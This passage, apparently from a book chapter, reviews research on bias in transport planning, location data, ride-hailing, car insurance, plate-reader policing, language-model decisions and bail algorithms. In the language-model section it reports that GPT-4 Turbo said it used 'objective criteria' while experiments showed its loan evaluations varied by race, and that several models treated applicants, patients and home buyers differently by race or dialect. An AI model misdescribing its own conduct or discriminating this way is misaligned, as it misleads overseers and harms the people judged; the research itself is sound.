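Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, the federal government paid 90% of the cost of the Interstate network, while state and local officials chose the routes. In Miami, planners ran Interstate 95 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black business and cultural life. They rejected a route along an abandoned railway that would have displaced far fewer people. In St Paul, Minnesota, Interstate 94 displaced one-seventh of the city's Black residents.

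To find out whether such cases were typical, Valenzuela-Casasempere (2026), in *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision*, used the 1950 census to identify about 456,000 people living in homes that highway construction later destroyed. Residents within two kilometres of a new highway were more likely to be Black and earned less than people further away. Federal engineers had drawn up advisory routes. The study found no such difference along the federal routes that states never built, although these also followed main roads and passed near city centres. The disparity therefore seems to have come from the states' changes to the federal plan.

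Highway builders often said they had chosen the cheapest land. *The racist history of America's interstate highway boom* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) pointed out that redlining had helped to make it cheap. *Highway Site Selection and Race* (2023) found that race also mattered beyond its effect on price. Among census tracts with similar land values, incomes and distances from the city centre, those with a larger share of the city's Black residents were more likely to get a highway. An increase of one standard deviation in that share had about the same effect as a 19–26% fall in land prices.

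The pattern may not hold in every city. A study of Detroit by another economist, Carter, found that land value predicted highway routes best and that the Black share of a neighbourhood had no separate effect. But if discrimination had already lowered land values in Black areas, a planner who cared only about cost would still have sent more highways through them. The objective of minimising cost could therefore do harm in the same way as training an algorithm to predict medical bills.

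### How a travel-demand model works

Transport planners forecast journeys with a method developed in Detroit and Chicago in the 1950s. In *Basing Transport Planning on Principles of Social Justice*, Martens (2006) argues that the method's four steps favour people who already travel a lot.

The first step estimates how many trips will start in each zone of the city. Planners sort households by size, income and car ownership, then use a survey to calculate the average number of daily trips for each type. If zone $i$ will have $N_{ih}$ households of type $h$, and such households make $r_h$ trips a day, the forecast is

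$$O_i = \sum_h N_{ih}\, r_h .$$

The second step divides those trips among destinations. A common formula is

$$T_{ij} = O_i \times \frac{A_j\, f(c_{ij})}{\sum_k A_k\, f(c_{ik})},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the number of trips from zone $i$ to zone $j$, $A_j$ measures the jobs and shops in $j$, and $f$ falls as the time and cost of the journey, $c_{ij}$, rise. The third step splits the trips between cars and public transport, and the fourth assigns them to particular roads and lines. Planners can then see which links will be overcrowded and estimate how much time a new road or bus route would save.

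In all these datasets, the label is a trip that somebody made. If someone turned down a job because no bus went there, the travel survey records only that they did not travel.

### A badly served district

Martens reproduces a typical table of trip rates in which a person living alone makes 0.94 trips a day with a car and 0.12 without one. Suppose that two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 such people. In North, 80% own a car. In South, only 20% do, and the bus comes once an hour. The forecasts are

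$$\text{North: } 8{,}000 \times 0.94 + 2{,}000 \times 0.12 = 7{,}760,$$

$$\text{South: } 2{,}000 \times 0.94 + 8{,}000 \times 0.12 = 2{,}840 .$$

The city can afford one project, which would cut five minutes from every trip in the district that gets it. It would save 647 hours a day in North and 237 in South. If the project costs the same in either district, North ranks higher in a standard cost-benefit analysis. South would rank higher only if its project saved almost 14 minutes a trip.

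Most such analyses value an hour of a poor person's time the same as an hour of a rich person's. Planners introduced this rule to avoid favouring the rich, but it doesn't help South much, because the calculation still multiplies the value of time by the number of trips.

Suppose that a frequent bus would let people without cars travel half as often as car owners, or 0.47 times a day. South's residents would then make 5,640 trips a day, almost twice the forecast, and the extra 2,800 trips are unmet demand. If South keeps its hourly bus, its residents will go on making about 2,840 trips. The next survey will then appear to confirm the forecast, even though the decision to keep the hourly bus helped produce that result, as happens with patrol maps.

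The real effect may be weaker. Dense, poor districts often have many bus passengers because few residents own cars, so an agency that allocates service by ridership will sometimes give these districts more of it. Newer models can also account for the effect of service quality on the number of trips. And an agency with a small budget has a good reason to run buses where many people will use them.

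Martens would start from need instead. Planners would set a minimum standard, such as the number of jobs, schools and clinics that residents can reach within a certain time, and give priority to areas below it. They would identify South's problem this way even if nobody there had made a trip. They would still use a demand model to decide how much capacity each link requires. Officials would also have to decide which journeys count as needs, and Martens accepts that they could become paternalistic.

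The amount of harm done by demand forecasts is much less clear than the amount done by the care-management algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare medical bills with blood tests, but transport agencies seldom have an equivalent record of the trips people wanted to make and couldn't.

### Surveys and pothole reports

Travel data can miss even the trips people do make. Household travel surveys ask people to list all their journeys on a particular day, and most decline. The main American survey, the National Household Travel Survey, had a response rate of about 16% in 2017. Surveys that sample home addresses also miss people with no fixed home. Statisticians give extra weight to groups with few replies, but this works only if the people who answered travel like those who didn't. A night cleaner with two jobs, for example, may make very unusual journeys and have little time to record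 them.

Smartphones can collect data more cheaply, but only from people who carry one and use the right app. In 2012 Boston released Street Bump, an app that used a phone's motion sensor to detect jolts while its owner drove, then sent the location of each jolt to the city. The following year Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, warned that repair crews might go mostly to young, affluent neighbourhoods because poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones.

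There is no good evidence that Street Bump diverted repairs from poor areas, though people often cite it as a case of discrimination. According to a 2014 White House report on big data, Boston recognised the risk and first gave the app to its own road inspectors, who covered every part of the city.

A city could also correct the counts by dividing each street's reports by the number of app users who drove there. Suppose two streets have identical potholes, and 1,000 cars a day hit the pothole on each street. If 2% of drivers run the app on one street and 0.5% on the other, the city receives 20 reports from the first and 5 from the second, which is one report per app user on both. This correction fails only on streets where hardly any app users drive, but those may be the streets that most need an inspector.

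### An audit using polling places

Commercial location data are harder to correct because buyers don't know who is in them. SafeGraph, an American company, collected location data from about 47 million devices through apps whose users had agreed to share their locations. During the covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several large cities used its counts of visits to shops, parks and other places.

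Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, needed an independent count of visitors, with their age and race, to test the data. They found one in North Carolina's voter records. Their sample contained 539,607 people who voted in person at 558 polling places on election day in 2018. For each place they calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{S - Z}{V},$$

where $S$ is the number of devices SafeGraph recorded that day, $Z$ is the average for the days before and after, and $V$ is the number of voters. If SafeGraph recorded 50 devices on election day and normally recorded 20, and 1,000 people voted, coverage was 3%.

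Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (rank correlation −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). Both correlations are weak, but they were more negative on election day than on any of the 40 ordinary weekdays the researchers checked, so lasting differences between the buildings probably don't explain the result.

The combined effect was large enough to matter for policy. Coston and colleagues divided the polling places into four groups by the age and race of their voters, and calculated how an agency would distribute supplies such as masks if it relied on SafeGraph's counts. The differences in the last column use unrounded figures.

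| Voters at the polling place | Share of all voters | Share of supplies using phone data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

Places with older voters and fewer white voters would have received over a third less than their share, during an epidemic that was especially dangerous for old people and had hit minority communities hard. An audit of age or race alone would have understated the problem, because places with younger voters also tended to have fewer white voters, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

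SafeGraph had published its own check, which compared its devices with the census and concluded that they represented the country well. That finding and the audit's can both be right, because a surplus of devices in one place can offset a shortage in another. The audit covers voters in one state, and it shows which places the data undercount but not which people. An older Black voter may be just as likely to appear in the data as a white voter at the same polling place.

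### Recent studies of transport models

*Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on travel data predicts people's next destinations equally well across racial and ethnic groups. The study used the phone records of about 4.9 million people in Texas. A prediction counted as correct if at least one of the model's 20 guesses was a place the person visited in the following week. Accuracy was 39.0% for white users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users.

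Nobody had recorded the users' race, so the researchers estimated it from census data for each user's home postcode area and assumed that the model was equally accurate for everyone within an area. The figures therefore show that the model was less accurate in areas with more Black residents, but they would not reveal any difference in accuracy between people living in the same area.

Kumar and colleagues then prioritized training data from groups for which the model did badly. This reduced the total gap between groups by up to 40%, mostly in the early stages of data collection, with little loss of accuracy. An algorithm had formed the groups by clustering people with similar movements and matching the cluster sizes to those of racial groups in the census. A cluster containing 12% of users doesn't necessarily contain the Black users, so the experiment is better evidence that sampling can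 even out errors between travel patterns than between races.

It is also unclear who benefits from more accurate predictions. An agency planning a clinic could serve Black residents better if it knew where they went. If an advertiser or a police force buys the predictions, some people might prefer that their movements be hard to predict.

Bike-sharing forecasts affect service more directly, because operators use them to decide where to put stations. A new station has no history, so a model has to predict its use from data on other stations. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) found that models built for this task still had unequal errors by income, and proposed correcting them during training, before the model's representation of a new station is fixed. In one New York test, the average error was 0.717 at the two new stations in low-income areas and 0.343 at the six in high-income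 areas. With so few stations, one unusual location could account for the difference.

*Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) aims to even out prediction errors across Chicago without demographic data, because collecting such data can raise legal and privacy problems. That would make a correction easier to adopt, but a city would still need demographic data to check whether it had worked.

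Measuring a model's errors against recorded trips leaves out unmet demand. A model that correctly predicts 2,840 trips in South and 7,760 in North is equally accurate in both, but would still direct the new service to North.

### Ride-hailing: cancellations and waits

Drivers' prejudice can affect service even when the software that assigns trips has no information about race. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (2020), Ge, Knittel and colleagues sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides along fixed routes in Boston. For each ride, the passenger used an account whose name, chosen at random, sounded either African American or white.

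Uber drivers saw a passenger's name only after accepting a request, and they were twice as likely to cancel when the name sounded African American. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and researchers found no effect on their cancellations. But a Lyft driver who disliked a name could ignore the request, which would not count as a cancellation, so the result doesn't show that Lyft's drivers were less prejudiced.

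The Uber cancellations did not lead to measurably longer waits, perhaps because another driver was usually nearby. An earlier working paper from the same project reported waits up to 35% longer in Seattle. That figure is still repeated, but the published abstract describes only the Boston experiment. The evidence best supports the conclusion that some Uber drivers discriminated and that, in Boston, the app found replacements quickly enough to prevent most of the resulting delay.

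Racial discrimination may be considerably worse in taxis than on Uber and Lyft. In a 2018 study in Los Angeles, Anne Brown found that taxi drivers were 73% more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white riders, and that Black riders waited several minutes longer. The racial gaps on Uber and Lyft were much smaller.

### Fares in Chicago

Prices are harder to study because a fare depends on the time, the route and how many drivers are nearby. Chicago made such research possible by requiring ride-hailing companies to publish data on every trip. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) analysed about 68 million rides from November 2018 to September 2019, after excluding shared rides and incomplete records. It compared the average fare per mile in each census tract with the demographics of the tract's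 residents.

For a characteristic such as the non-white share of residents, they split the tracts at a threshold $t$ and calculated

$$d(t) = \frac{\text{mean fare below } t - \text{mean fare above } t}{\text{standard deviation of fares}} .$$

They repeated this for many thresholds and combined the results. Fares per mile were higher for trips ending in tracts where a larger share of residents were non-white (combined figure −0.32) or in poverty (−0.28), by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The largest demographic effect was for age (0.69), with higher fares in areas where fewer residents were over 40.

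The companies' formulas could produce this pattern without using race. Uber charges for time as well as distance, and trips to less white areas took longer per mile. The effect on duration was −0.31, almost the same as the effect on fares, so slower trips may explain much of the difference in fares. A shortage of drivers could also raise prices. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that some drivers avoid Black neighbourhoods, or that bonuses draw drivers to other parts of the city. If so, the algorithm would raise fares for residents of Black neighbourhoods because of drivers' choices.

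Taxi fares showed no significant relationship with an area's racial mix, which makes the ride-hailing result more interesting. But the comparison is rough, because the taxi data covered fewer tracts and included more than 1,000 rides priced at over $1,000 a mile, which the researchers had to filter out. Uber replied that correlation was not causation and that the study had left out trip purpose, land use and time of day. That is a reasonable objection to calling the algorithm biased, but the higher average fares could still burden residents, whatever caused them.

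The companies did not publish data on ride requests, the supply of drivers or passengers. The lack of passenger data matters most for claims about individuals. Suppose everyone pays $2.40 a mile in an area where 80% of residents are Black and $2.00 in one where 20% are, and the two areas have equal numbers of rides. If passengers resemble residents, Black passengers pay an average of $2.32 and white passengers $2.08. But if visitors take most of the rides and 20% of passengers are Black in both areas, both groups pay an average of $2.20.

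Area data can show that journeys to some neighbourhoods cost more, but not whether a Black passenger pays more than a white passenger for the same journey. An experiment like the one in Boston could test this by having people with different accounts request the same trip at the same moment and comparing the prices.

### Car insurance by postcode

Car insurers set prices partly by where the customer keeps the car. They estimate the expected cost of claims,

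$$\text{expected cost} = \text{claims per car} \times \text{average cost of a claim},$$

and add their expenses and profit. If 5% of drivers in one postcode make a claim in a year and 6% in another, and a claim costs $8,000 on average in both, the expected costs are $400 and $480. An insurer could justify charging 20% more for claims in the second postcode. It would be harder to justify charging 50% more.

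ProPublica and Consumer Reports used this reasoning in 2017 to compare quotes in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas for the same safe driver in postcodes where insurers had paid out similar amounts per car. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more, on average, in postcodes with mostly minority residents than in white postcodes with similar risk. The differences were smaller in California, where the law requires insurers to give the most weight to a customer's driving record, annual mileage and years of experience.

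Insurers replied that they don't collect data on customers' race and that location predicts theft, crashes and repair costs. They also objected that the journalists had used average payouts for all companies, while each company sets prices from its own claims. This objection is fair for any one insurer, whose customers may differ from the average. It is less convincing as an explanation of the results for nearly every company in Illinois, because their combined claims make up the average. Still, the journalists could not see each company's data, so they could not rule out differences in risk that the averages didn't show.

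In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice reported in 2022 that drivers paid at least £280 a year more for car insurance in areas where most residents were people of colour. Its test shoppers found no significant difference in price between white and minority customers at the same postcode. If this is right, white drivers in those areas also pay more, and hiding customers' names from insurers would not reduce the gap.

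Insurers have a good argument for using location when it reflects the cost of claims, since otherwise drivers in safer areas would pay more. But a careful driver can't change how often neighbours crash, and areas with high claims are often those that earlier housing discrimination pushed Black families into. Regulators could at least require insurers to show, from their own claims data, that price differences between postcodes match differences in cost.

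### Number-plate data and vehicle stops

A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. The simplest use is to check plates against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. With enough cameras, an agency can also reconstruct journeys and search for unusual ones. Where it puts the cameras determines whose journeys it can examine. In 2010, residents of Birmingham, England, discovered that the police had used counter-terrorism money to install more than 200 cameras, many of them plate readers, in two mainly Muslim areas. The police never switched them on, and removed them after protests.

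The US Border Patrol runs a much larger system. Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, that an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. An agent reviews the flagged journey and may ask local police to stop the car. The officer then finds another legal reason for the stop, such as a minor traffic offence, which conceals the tip from the driver. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return.

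The cameras extend well beyond the border, to places such as Phoenix and Detroit. The agency has also used other organizations' readers. It had access for a time to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one private company, Flock Safety, which said it had since paused the arrangement.

In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the Mexican border. The officer cited him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but the Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search found no contraband. The officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo over thousands of dollars in cash, which the driver's supervisor said had come from Latino customers who usually paid that way. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the trucking company's owner estimated the legal costs at $20,000.

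Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it does so under a strict policy framework and constitutional protections. It declined to describe particular operations. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency to ask for details.

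Former officials disagree about how well the system works. One who had worked on it in California said its success rate at finding contraband was 85% once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After a search of another flagged driver, Alek Schott, found nothing, a Texas deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". None of these is a measured rate. Measuring one would require a complete record of the stops, including those that found nothing. Even then, the agency would not know what was in the cars it let pass.

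There is good reason to suspect that the programme affects Latino drivers more than others. Many of the cameras are near the southern border, where many counties have a Latino majority, and short trips to the region are normal for people with relatives there. A rule that ignores ethnicity could therefore flag Latino drivers more often without being any better at finding smugglers among them. But Tau and Burke could not establish how many people the programme had stopped and had no breakdown by race. The evidence from interviews, court files and individual cases is much weaker than the arrest data and field trials available for patrol software. To measure the effect by group, an outside auditor would need the ethnicity of the drivers stopped and the share of searches in each group that found contraband.

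## Language models: prejudice learned from text

Patrol software and credit scores learn from records that institutions keep. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing. A lender, hospital or housing site later applies it to a particular decision. The prejudice of writers who had nothing to do with lending, medicine or housing can therefore affect that decision.

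### How text prediction absorbs associations

In the first stage of training, the model reads a passage and estimates the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). The objective is to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually came next. Suppose that writers who mention a nurse follow up with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. One that gives them 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. The objective rewards the model for matching what people write, whether that reflects the facts about nurses, a stereotype or some of both. In the same way, a model can link a first name to a neighbourhood, or a dialect to the word "lazy".

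Developers then have people compare or rate the model's answers, and train it to produce more of the kind those raters prefer. This discourages overt prejudice, because a rater can recognise an insult. It is less effective against prejudice in decisions, because a rater who reads one loan refusal can't tell whether the model would have approved the same loan under another name.

A model's statements about its own fairness are therefore poor evidence of how it behaves. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. Its answer was that it relied on "objective criteria" and ignored personal characteristics, but their experiments showed that its evaluations varied with applicants' race.

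### The paired test

Like Joe Collier at St George's, researchers test for this kind of discrimination by submitting a file twice with only a name, a stated race or a dialect changed. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names, and those from "Lakisha" or "Jamal" received fewer replies than those from "Emily" or "Greg".

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, define the bias of a scoring rule $h$ under such a test as

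$$\text{bias}_T(h) = E\bigl[h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))\bigr],$$

where $X$ is an application, and $T(X,m)$ and $T(X,f)$ are versions edited to look like a man's and a woman's. If the male versions score 14.2 on average and the female versions 13.9, the bias is 0.3 points. The rest of the file is identical, so the edit must have caused any difference too large to be chance. Researchers often have to repeat each request, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

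### African American English

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for prejudice against a dialect in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked for predictions about the writers without mentioning race. The models linked African American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice against the dialect.

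Those models are now several generations old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model. They had the models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a dialect version and a standard version, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the within-pair differences, a moderate effect. The gap for determination was close to zero.

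The gaps generally grew when the models processed both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by 52%, but the effect did not consistently rise in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialects made the side-by-side gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model, so later training had not reliably removed overt prejudice either. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score, but this narrowed the gap for only about half the traits.

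Paid workers had written the standard versions, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect more careful writing. Rating a tweet is also very different from choosing an employee. The study is good evidence that dialect still affected these models' judgements, but it doesn't show how often anyone would lose a job as a result.

### Mortgage files

Bowen and colleagues tested a language model on a task closer to a real decision. They took 1,000 American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In a later presentation of the project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported the results of further experiments that signalled race only through the applicant's name or city.

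| Signal of race | Shortfall in approvals for Black applicants (percentage points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City only | 0.3 (could be chance) | 0.06 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 |

When the prompt stated the applicant's race, being Black reduced the chance of approval about twice as much as a 61-point drop in credit score. The gap was wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant's chance of approval was 13.3 percentage points lower and the interest rate was 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $35,700 over 30 years. Hispanic applicants faced a smaller penalty, while Asian applicants did about as well as white ones. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI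 showed similar patterns.

Lenders are not allowed to consider race in these decisions, so the results for names and cities are more relevant to practice. Those gaps are much smaller, but they still matter because a customer-service system will usually have the customer's name.

The instruction to use no bias worked well here, but such instructions are unreliable. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of applications that real lenders had denied. Each pair described the same applicant, once in the original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage.

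Llama 3.1 8B denied the original version 12.0 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Telling it to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut the average gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. An instruction to follow the law against credit discrimination raised Qwen2.5 7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

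Mistral 7B had almost no gap in denials (0.6 points), but its reasons for denial differed by neighbourhood. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as the reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason that vague, and an audit of approval rates alone would have missed the difference.

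These gaps may overstate what a lender would see. Agarwal and colleagues included no credit scores in the prompts, so the models had little other information to use. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) supports this concern, since it found that differences in interest rates by stated race were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial detail. Agarwal and colleagues also did not use the chat format that most of the models were trained on.

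### Emergency patients

A group can receive more medical care than others and still be treated wrongly. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented each case once without a social description and 23 more times, each with a different description, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine other models answered four questions about each version, giving 432,000 responses.

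Across the models, Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender patients were more likely to be classed as urgent, but only by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income patients. The largest differences were in mental health assessments.

Omar and colleagues published a larger version in 2025, with nine models, 1,000 cases, 32 descriptions and more than 1.7 million responses. Its findings, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, followed the same pattern. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, even though the medical details were the same.

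The tests for high-income patients are the clearest sign of unfairness, since income doesn't change what a scan can reveal. Other differences are harder to judge. Homelessness can affect whether it is safe to send a patient home, so a model that recommends admitting homeless patients more often is not necessarily prejudiced. The study had no patient outcomes to check the recommendations against. It also tested the models without a doctor reviewing their answers, and a doctor might reject a pointless psychiatric referral.

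### Housing advice

American law forbids estate agents to steer buyers towards or away from areas because of race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, a National Fair Housing Alliance study, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models steer buyers in this way. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to recommend postcodes in four cities to buyers who either stated their race or left it out.

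Steering varied by city, model and request. When a request stated no other preferences, usually only one of the seven models steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents in Chicago, Houston or New York, but more models did so in Los Angeles. Adding preferences generally increased the number of models that steered, but in Houston it removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers. For a family home in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black buyers to mostly Black postcodes on the South Side, often with low incomes and high poverty, and directed other buyers with the same preferences mainly to the North Side.

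Newer models did better on a narrower task. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 a fixed list of 120 New York rentals and asked for five that suited a described renter. Lo changed the renter's name or added that the renter had a housing voucher. Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the remaining one, Claude's suggestions for voucher holders were $27.60 a month closer to the cheapest suitable listings, which favours them. The neighbourhoods' income and racial mix did not differ significantly.

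This finding is encouraging, but the test could have missed a difference of $50 a month. The finding also doesn't contradict the steering results, because the models in this test could not choose which neighbourhoods to search. Nobody has yet run both tasks on the same models, so the improvement could come from better models, the fixed list or both.

Some earlier tests found a gap in the opposite direction. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make a range of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Without special instructions, it tended to favour women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and to disfavour people over 60. Paired tests can detect unequal treatment in either direction, and developers who train a model to avoid one kind can cause the other.

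### Admissions scores and text embeddings

Organisations can also use language models to turn documents into embeddings, which serve as features for an ordinary prediction rule. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar numbers. Isley and colleagues studied what happens when the documents are sound but the label is biased.

One study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored by admissions officers on a scale of 4 to 20. It treated these scores as the truth, then created a biased label by adding an average of $b$ points to men's scores and subtracting the same amount from women's. A standard statistical model learned to predict the biased label from embeddings of the CVs, essays, references and transcripts, without being given the applicant's gender.

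If the bias depends only on gender, a model that predicts the label perfectly from the embeddings has

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias with true labels} + 2b \times \text{gender signal}.$$

The gender signal measures how much the edits change the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. Here it was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. With true labels, the model favoured women by 0.64 points, so $b = 2.5$ should produce a bias of about $-0.64 + 5 \times 0.91 = 3.9$ points in favour of men. The measured results broadly followed the formula. At $b = 2.5$, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants, and the true quality of that group fell.

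Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender did not solve the problem. A model could still identify gender from the edited documents with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The researchers propose deciding first which criteria should count. With the admissions staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 items on matters such as coursework, work experience and the content of references. GPT-5 models scored every application on these items, and the prediction rule used only those scores. Its bias in the paired test was almost zero at every value of $b$, and it selected the most women and the strongest group overall. It was less accurate than the embeddings at predicting the biased label but more accurate at predicting the true scores. This is a practical example of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that extra features can make predictions worse.

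The test suited the rubric because admissions officers supplied both the rubric's criteria and the scores treated as correct. A rubric also can't correct a bias that works through its own items. When the researchers biased the label toward economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rubric model still passed the paired test, but the quality of the group it selected fell as the bias grew.

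### What a paired test cannot detect

A model can pass a paired test and still select unfairly. Isley and colleagues also tried averaging each applicant's scores from the male and female versions of the file, which guarantees zero bias on that test. This method selected fewer women and a weaker group than the rubric did. The embeddings had probably missed some qualifications more common among the women, and signs of gender had partly made up for the omission until averaging removed their effect.

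Paired tests also hold constant everything else in the file, including differences that earlier discrimination produced. For example, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real approved loans with the borrowers' actual credit scores and no mention of race. It recommended interest rates 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. After the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the gap fell to 0.06 points, which could be due to chance. A paired test of the same prompt would not detect any gap, because the prompt doesn't mention race and so there is nothing to change.

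The 0.30-point gap may still be unfair, since redlining and unreported rent affect the credit files behind those measures. In the sample, the late-payment rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. The sample is too small to show whether the higher interest rates matched a higher risk. That would take many more loans with known repayments, and even those would leave out the people whom lenders had refused.

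## Algorithms compared with the people they assist or replace

A bank that discards an unfair score will probably hand lending decisions back to loan officers, and whether that helps applicants depends on how the officers treat them. In the Los Angeles policing trial, the racial mix of arrests was about the same whether officers used the algorithm's map or an analyst's. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol did better on average than older hot-spot maps. The most detailed comparisons come from American bail courts, where hundreds of judges handle similar cases and the courts record what released defendants do next.

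### The missing outcomes of jailed defendants

At a bail hearing, which often lasts a few minutes, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. Judges are supposed to release most people while limiting the number who miss a court date or commit a new crime. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

Suppose an algorithm would have released a man whom a judge jailed. A researcher could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same record. But the judge saw him in court and may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as whether any relatives came to support him. If that information was useful, the assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is.

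Differences between judges offer a way round this. Courts often assign judges to shifts by rota, so each judge gets a roughly random mix of defendants, yet some release far more than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 15 miss court. A researcher can use the algorithm to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 that it would have jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

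The researcher knows every outcome in this comparison. But the method can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge. It also assumes that the two judges are about equally good at using information missing from the file.

### Fewer missed court dates in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used defendants' current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict who would miss court. Judges had released almost half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed court.

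The study also simulated replacing the judges entirely, with "crime" defined as missing a court date. If the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. If it had kept crime at the judges' level, it could have jailed 41.9% fewer people. The simulation also showed falls in arrests for violent and other offences. Missed court dates are a better label than arrests in one respect, because they don't depend on where police patrol.

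Ranking defendants purely by risk would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of people in jail from 89% to 90%. A version that kept the share at 89% had almost the same benefit, and one that released every racial group at the same rate still reduced missed court dates by about 23%. Both versions need information on race to set release rates, which could create legal problems.

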